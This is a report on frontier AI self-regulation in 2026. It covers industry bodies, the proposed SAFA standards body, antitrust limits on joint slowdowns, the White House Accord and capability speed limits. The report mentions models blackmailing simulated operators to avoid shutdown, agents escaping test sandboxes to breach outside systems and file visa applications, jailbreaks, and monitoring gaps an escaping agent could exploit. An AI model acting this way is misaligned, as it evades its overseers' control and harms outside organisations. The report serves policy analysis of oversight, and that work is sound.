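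The Forum's technical reports cover mostly the same topics as the companies' safety frameworks: how to set capability thresholds, test for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. They are useful to a developer writing its first framework. But no member has to follow them, and a report that six competitors can all accept will probably stay close to what they already do.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. For example, a company that finds a way to trick its model into helping with a biological weapon can warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness. This kind of cooperation is fairly easy to sustain because the company giving the warning loses very little, whereas it would lose much more by telling rivals about a planned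 training run.

The Forum does not audit or penalise its members. If a member started a large training run without assessing the risks, the Forum would have no procedure for finding out and no sanction to apply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were members when they weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which no Forum rule prohibited.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

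In the summer of 2025, two of the Forum's members tested each other's models. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some outer safeguards on its models so that these would not interfere with the tests. Both published their results that August.

Anthropic looked for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing to help simulated users with things like drug synthesis and attack planning. All the models, including Anthropic's own, sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down, in artificial scenarios that gave them a strong reason to.

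OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

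A rival makes a good tester in some ways, because it has the expertise and computing power and no reason to overlook a competitor's faults, except perhaps fear of equally harsh treatment in return. But Anthropic warned that the comparisons were imperfect, partly because it knew its own models much better. Relations were also delicate. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said access for safety tests would continue.

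Customers were already using all six models, so the tests could not delay a release, let alone a training run. A rival that reviewed a training run before it began would need to know its size, data and expected capability. Companies guard this information closely, and competition lawyers do not want rivals to exchange it.

### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money so that the organisation could attract first-rate engineers and pay for large-scale tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working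 to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

Nearly everything else known about the plan comes from anonymous sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, cites people familiar with the matter who said the three companies wanted to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

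The same anonymous sources say the companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for it. In 李's retelling, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the effort stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with that account. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

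According to these reports, SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into definite standards of practice.

That last task could matter for reviews before training. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and a common standard could specify when an assessment is appropriate. For instance, it might require one before any run that will use four times the effective compute of the last model tested, which is the interval in METR's template policy. But so far, the reports mention only pre-deployment testing.

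The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a testing centre, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complicated tests. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If SAFA became the main tester, the government might rely on the companies' own organisation to tell it how dangerous their models are.

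It was also unclear who would belong to SAFA and which models it would cover. SAFA itself would set the benchmarks for deciding whether a model needs assessment. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later if capable enough.

The people under discussion for SAFA raise questions about its independence. Possible chief executives included Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached both. 李 lists Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, as possible scientific advisers, but cautions that nobody had formally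 contacted some of the people on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but either would have a conflict of interest to manage, because METR might need SAFA's certification as an auditor and SAFA would be writing rules for OpenAI.

The companies do not appear to have launched SAFA or announced its leaders by early December 2026.

### How FINRA works, and what SAFA would lack

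FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but its power comes from federal law. A brokerage firm that deals with the public must join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels can therefore no longer deal with the public.

FINRA inspects its member firms regularly, and the riskier ones more often. It can demand documents and testimony, fine a firm, order it to repay customers, and bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine.

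The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought that a private body acting without that review was probably exercising power that belongs to the government.

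| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers that deal with the public | Terms undecided, and no law requires anyone to join |
| Inspections | Regular, with a right to demand records | Certified auditors and perhaps its own tests, but no reported right to inspect |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | No enforcement powers announced |
| Government oversight | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None planned |

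SAFA could make up for some of this by contract. Members could agree to admit inspectors and pay fines, and a court could enforce the agreement. But a company facing a $50 million fine for skipping a review could leave SAFA and go on training models, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA has to stop working as a broker. Leaving SAFA would hurt a developer only if others penalized it for leaving, for instance if insurers or government departments refused to deal with non-members.

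FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, and most contribute only a small share of its budget. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a third of its funding.

李 cites someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries about risk by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. Judging by the reported plans, this is a fair criticism of SAFA. SAFA would not be equivalent to FINRA, but it would improve on the Forum if it wrote precise standards and certified good auditors, because outsiders could then say exactly which promise a company had broken.

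Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to want more than SAFA could provide. Mathur reports that by the end of November, Amodei was calling for a law requiring developers to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model. The law would have government agencies or licensed third parties test models, and it would let regulators block a training run as well as a release.

### Objections from Meta, Nvidia and smaller developers

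Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat. Huang calls AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves and worries that regulation would slow innovation. In The Straits Times, he dismisses predictions that AI could destroy humanity as "not grounded on science".

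Nvidia has an obvious interest in the matter because it sells chips to the companies that would be slowing down. Huang still has a point about engineering. The 2026 incidents involved a misconfigured network and monitors that nobody had switched on, and better engineering would have prevented much of the trouble. But engineers in other fields routinely use common standards. Also, if every company judges its own work, as Zuckerberg prefers, a careful developer cannot know whether its rivals are being as careful.

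Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them. He has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with those companies, but the worry is reasonable, especially for developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Suppose SAFA required developers to monitor all use of a model and to be able to shut it off within a minute. OpenAI could do this because its models run on computers it controls. A company that had published its model's weights could not, however harmless the model was. Defenders of the rule could reply that releasing weights is risky precisely because a dangerous model can't be recalled. That is a good argument for applying the rule to very capable models, but a poor one for applying it to weaker models that happen to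 compete with the founders' cheaper products. It therefore matters a great deal where SAFA sets its benchmarks and whether open developers have a say in them.

American companies have misused standards in this way. Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to the manufacturers. The association's real expertise in fire safety made its code worth controlling.

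OpenAI wants common standards to apply beyond the three companies and the United States. In a September post about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), it proposed international technical standards for what counts as good evidence of safety and how rigorous safeguards should be. Business Today reports that OpenAI thinks such standards would prevent a patchwork of national rules and help countries that lack technical expertise. They would also address the collective action problem, in which each developer hesitates to take precautions alone. OpenAI said discussions should cover both open and closed models.

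OpenAI asked the US government to lead this effort, and Sam Altman argued for national and international standards before the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei worries that a halt by American companies would let authoritarian states get ahead. An international standard would partly address that worry, but only if those states adopted it and others could check that they had, and OpenAI's proposal is far from meeting those conditions.

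### Why agreeing to slow down differs from agreeing on a test

Any joint body of competitors has to consider the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did some good. They treat most joint standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

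Suppose three developers agree that none of them will start a large training run until outside experts have tried and failed to escape from its sandbox. One passes in March and another in May, and each starts as soon as it passes. They are still competing, and the one with better engineers gets ahead. If they instead agree that nobody will start before May, the developer that was ready in March and its customers have to wait two months because its rivals asked it to. A court would be much more suspicious of the second agreement.

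Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. Sharing vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques resembles the exchange of cybersecurity information, which the two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause concern. Discussions about release dates, spending on training and the pace of innovation are riskier. The distinction is not sharp, since a test that nobody could pass for a year would have much the same effect as an agreed delay. Agreed numerical limits on capability would be even closer to a limit on output.

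A good motive may not protect competitors who agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that had barred its engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

This is a problem for joint pauses. If neither of two developers wants to stop alone, they could agree to stop together. But antitrust law exists to prevent agreements with the same structure, such as two shops agreeing to raise prices because both would earn more. Price fixing hurts customers, while a joint pause might make everyone safer, but after the 1978 decision, developers could have trouble persuading a court to consider that benefit.

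### The request for a waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei recognised the problem when he called for a slowdown on 12 September. He wrote that the government need not take part in talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied the same day that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's lobbying, also said that the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

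Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they were partly talking about different things. Existing law lets companies discuss test methods, but it does not necessarily let them agree on how fast to train. By October, the requests had apparently grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

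Calls for an antitrust exemption were poorly received. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two antitrust agencies, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he describes the combination as a way for established companies to protect themselves from challengers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

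Former officials from the Biden administration also opposed an antitrust exemption, for a different reason. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). According to Mondaq, the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance instead of an exemption.

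Guidance would help SAFA more than it would help a joint pause. The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration and say whether it intends to challenge the plan, and a clear set of rules on testing and incident reports would be a good candidate for such a review. But guidance covers only what the agencies will do. According to Mondaq, courts may find it persuasive, but private parties can still sue.

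On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the main evidence is that on 12 September Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

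The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They do not mind if a company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask the government for regulation or even an exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Several executives said publicly that a slowdown would be wise, but that is not obviously an agreement, and OpenAI launched two new models within two weeks of Amodei's essay. Still, competitors can reach an understanding without signing anything, and the essay openly asked rivals to cooperate. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the companies later set a common pace through a body like SAFA.

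SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company from the others. The ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement. If the plaintiffs win, antitrust law entitles them to three times their losses, so even a weak case gives the companies' lawyers a reason to stop them from discussing the pace of training when they meet.

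## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is a joint safety commitment that contains no promise about pace. Its signatories include all four companies that the subscribers had accused in their lawsuit eleven days earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered the government to adopt the term on the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

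### Four layers and their deadlines

The accord's commitments fit on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". The September text included no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed in December |
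|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
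| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a first review by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Its wording on hacking came after a series of incidents at companies that signed the accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed test incidents.

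The first layer covers training, so it goes further than the 2023 pledges, which were mainly about release. It also omits the words "as appropriate", which weakened the Seoul pledge. But it applies only once training is under way, so a company could start a run without reviewing the risks and still comply with the accord, as long as it monitored the model from then on.

The December deadlines are in an odd order. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have little to compare the company's controls with. The board committee should meet by the day the standards are due, probably before any audit is finished, and would then have to rely on information from the company's own staff. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies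 "will aim" to hold this meeting, so even that is not a firm commitment.

The statement also changes the auditor's job. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but in the statement, the company hires the auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor that monitored the models would be one of the controls, and somebody else would have to check its work. This may just be loose wording, but a company and its auditor would need to agree on the auditor's role before signing a contract.

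### How a weak control could pass an audit

American auditors check whether the controls behind a listed company's accounts would prevent or catch a serious error if everyone followed them, and whether people do follow them. The accord has auditors check that controls are "operating as intended", which covers only the second check. Because the company decides how its controls are intended to work, a badly designed control could pass.

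Suppose a company requires staff to answer every monitoring alert by 9 a.m. on the next working day. An auditor checks a year of records, finds that they always did, and concludes that the control operates as intended. But if an agent escapes from its sandbox at 6 p.m. on a Friday, staff may not look at the alert for 63 hours. In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the alert came about 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, so a 63-hour response would have come more than a day too late.

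A rival that aims to answer alerts within 30 minutes but sometimes takes 45 would do worse in the audit even though it is far safer. Companies therefore have a reason to set easy targets, much as they do under California's law.

A demanding auditor could reply that the accord does state a purpose. The companies promise "robust" controls that ensure their models do not hack anyone, and a 63-hour gap plainly does not ensure that. This seems the better reading. But the company chooses and hires the auditor, and the accord does not name anyone to settle disagreements about its meaning.

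Financial auditors can use an external standard. Many American companies judge their financial controls against a framework from COSO, a group of accounting organisations. KPMG's *The COSO 2013 Framework* (2017) summarises its principles, which include that the board should be independent of management and that staff should answer for the controls they run. Frontier AI has no framework with the same standing. The companies that signed the accord promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These, or the planned industry body, could eventually fill the gap.

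The accord is also vague about the internal team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the choices a company has to make. Its internal auditors could examine the models, for instance by checking whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are valid. They could also examine the systems around the models, such as access controls and logging. The company must decide who does this work, how often, and with what access, and the accord leaves all of that open. The accord does call for the team to make sure that problems get fixed, which is sensible if other people do the fixing, because a team that repaired a monitor and then certified it would be reviewing its own work.

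The board committee resembles the audit committee that the SEC requires of every US company listed on an exchange, as EY explains in its guide for audit committee members. Federal rules define independence for audit committees and, for example, bar members from accepting consulting fees from the company. The accord uses the word "independent" but doesn't define it. Independence also means less at Meta than at most companies, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

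### What the accord leaves out

The accord does not require companies to publish what their auditors find. The auditors report to the board committee, so if they found that a monitor had been off for a month, the public might never know. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better in this respect because METR publishes its own assessments.

The accord has no penalties, and nobody can enforce it in court. However, Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

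The FTC could still act against a company that lied about its audits. It has the power to act against companies that deceive consumers, and has used it against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the government task force that agreed on the December deadlines. But the FTC would need evidence of deception, and a company that discloses little about its audits makes few statements that could be false.

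Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Six favourable audits would therefore not show that the six companies were equally safe, because one auditor might have spent three months attacking the monitoring system while another only read the company's description of it.

Two important developers, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord, although both had made the 2023 and Seoul pledges. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed to it. The chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing, but this matters less because neither is a leading developer of frontier models.

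Microsoft did sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with nine other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six countries, including France and Canada. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Shared alerts would be a useful addition to the accord, which only requires a company to tell its own board. But the Paris Call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and each company can decide when outside testing is appropriate. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so neither the Paris Call nor the accord covers all the leading American developers.

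### Why supporters wanted a voluntary accord

Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the accord grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. The two discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Huang then helped gather support.

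The best argument for the accord is that Zuckerberg and Huang signed it, even though both had opposed a joint regulator. The accord also covers xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index that summer. An outside auditor, even one with a vague task, could make more difference at xAI than at a company that already works with several evaluators.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while Congress has not passed a comparable law. In the accord, the companies accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so, companies that already have auditors and board committees should find the law easier to follow.

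The administration had its own reasons for supporting the accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing. The administration also objects to the patchwork of state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as inconsistent and costly. The accord is the same in every state, although it does not replace any state's law.

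Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, given the promise to hire outside auditors. But Zuckerberg drafted the text, which lets each company set its own standards, so it is unlikely to constrain Meta very much.

### The government's own testers

None of the four layers gives the government a role. The government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department centre that began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI works by agreement with developers and tests mainly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

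In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the systems it was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But CAISI depends on developers to give it access, and it cannot stop a training run.

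On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks, and describes the accord as a step in the opposite direction, towards self-policing. Like most outside tests, the federal review takes place once the model already exists.

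The June order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Secrecy prevents developers from training models to pass the tests, but the public won't know what a passing model was tested on. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for the reviews and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

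Federal testers and private auditors could complement each other. The government can run classified tests that a private auditor may not be allowed to see, while an auditor inside a company can check whether the monitors were on during training. The accord does not call for them to share their findings.

The administration's main link with the companies is the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that met them in December. Trump announced it on 4 October, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. The first layer is supposed to prevent this kind of unintended access, and the force responded only afterwards. The force is due to report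 on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, just after the last of the companies' deadlines.

### What the six companies had done by early December

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, stresses that the pledges remain voluntary even though they have deadlines. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so a company that had announced nothing was not yet late.

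Anthropic and OpenAI have done the most, but largely because of promises they made before the accord. Anthropic's agreement with METR already resembles the third layer. OpenAI has a board committee and a monitoring system, but of its four outside assessments, only Apollo's includes a direct check of whether the monitors work. Neither company appears to have said which evaluator, if any, will serve as its auditor under the accord.

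Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named an auditor. All four had already published safety frameworks, which cover part of the first layer. xAI may have the most to do, because it had not named anyone with the authority to act on its thresholds when the Future of Life Institute reviewed it.

Finding an auditor can take weeks. Anthropic reached an agreement with METR almost five weeks after publicly offering access on 12 September, and OpenAI took about nine weeks to reach terms with its four evaluators. A company that started looking after the December meeting would have four weeks to find an auditor.

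## Proposed limits on how fast capabilities grow

None of the accord's four layers limits how quickly a company may make its models more capable. In 2026 employees and leaders of the largest developers proposed such a limit. Developers would agree on a level of capability, and each would have to show that its safeguards are good enough for a stronger model before going past that level. They would then agree on a higher limit and repeat the process.

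Safety frameworks can contain similar rules, but under a common limit a careful developer would not fall behind a rival that had chosen easier thresholds.

### From a staff statement to Amodei's five principles

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that developers agree on an annual cap on capability growth in the most powerful AI, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). Senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone in a public statement in July 2026. That pressure is hard to relieve from inside one company because its managers worry about competitors.

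Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in September. He wrote that doing so had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. He now favored it because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how misaligned agents could act as a group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

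Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but Amodei did not say how to measure that rate.

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two principles are pacing the frontier as a whole and a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that above certain capability thresholds, regulators could stop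 training or deployment if safety assurances were missing, without having to identify an imminent danger.

Under the proposed speed limit, a developer with a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to develop capabilities further. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the authorities could extend it considerably.

Suppose a developer has a new model, and building its successor would take 120 days with the old model's help or 60 with the new one's. If the developer must wait 90 days before using the new model, it does three-quarters of the work in that time and the rest in 15 days. The total is 105 days, 45 more than with no wait. With a 14-day wait, the total would be 67 days, only 7 more than with none.

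Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, but alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Besides postponing pretraining, Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and will not see when it starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, so it could label a borderline project as exempt. These are fair criticisms, although Anthropic had already told investors in its October stock market filing about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. METR's embedded team could in principle check compliance with the 14-day rule using records of who used a new model and for what.

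### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal about five hours after Amodei's essay. They asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they have the necessary safeguards. The limits could change over time.

Altman and Brockman want companies and countries to keep competing, partly because they think competition prevents a concentration of power. But they warn that humans might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and Portfolio reports that they expect every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

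As Infobae points out, Altman and Brockman's proposal has no number, deadline or arbiter, and no role for government. They do suggest a measure to use alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that measure eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To test the model, a developer takes a text that was not in the training data and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

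loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, also known as log-perplexity. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2.01, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A loss of 0.6 gives about 1.82.

Two developers can compare these numbers only if they use the same text. Computer code has many predictable brackets and repeated names, so a model may have a lower loss on code than on a novel. A model would also have an unfair advantage if the text was in its training data but not in the other model's.

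Developers must also split the text into tokens in the same way. Suppose the negative log-probabilities for a passage add up to 700. If one developer's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.7 and the perplexity is 2.01. If another developer's software splits it into 800, the loss is 0.875 and the perplexity is 2.40, although both models predicted the whole passage equally well.

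Dividing by the size of the text in bytes avoids this problem. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may need to report this figure, called bits per byte. Microsoft has already published a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's figure because Microsoft uses the same tokens and has special access to OpenAI's test text.

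### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published losses for its models going back to GPT-3.5. The table adds each model's perplexity and, where available, its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The scores come from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
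|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| The model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | – |

The loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then fell steeply. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further cut of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

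METR's estimate depends on the quality of OpenAI's data, which come from a small sample of the company's own code. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not be corrected for this change. If the newer method produces fewer tokens, uncorrected figures understate the earlier progress and overstate the acceleration.

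The philosopher Toby Ord has raised another doubt, that recent models do better on a test made of code because they train more on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous material for 19 models with public weights. The choice of text made little difference to his results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

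### Why OpenAI wants to use it

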